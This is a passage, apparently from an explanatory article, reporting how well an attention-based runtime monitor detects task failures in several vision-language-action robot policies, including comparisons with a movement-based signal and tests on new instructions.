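| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

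The monitor detected 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. Two of the policies had 15 or fewer failures, so their detection rates are uncertain. In most of the undetected failures, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it.

The same procedure also works on the robot's movements instead of attention. Darwish and colleagues found that this version detected 72%, 80%, 100% and 100% of failures, in the order of the table. Attention caught about ten more failures than movements on OpenVLA and one more on OpenVLA-OFT, while movements caught one more on UniVLA, so the advantage of attention comes almost entirely from OpenVLA. How the monitor uses attention also matters, since the share of attention on the named objects alone detected only 40% to 82% of failures.

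They also generated 87 new instructions by combining actions and objects, 24 of which the robot should have been able to carry out. None of the four policies completed any of them. The monitor rejected all of OpenVLA's attempts, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar instruction would have done equally well. All of the runs were simulated, with the objects in fixed positions. When every outline except the gripper's came from an image-segmentation program instead of the simulator, detection fell by at most five percentage points.
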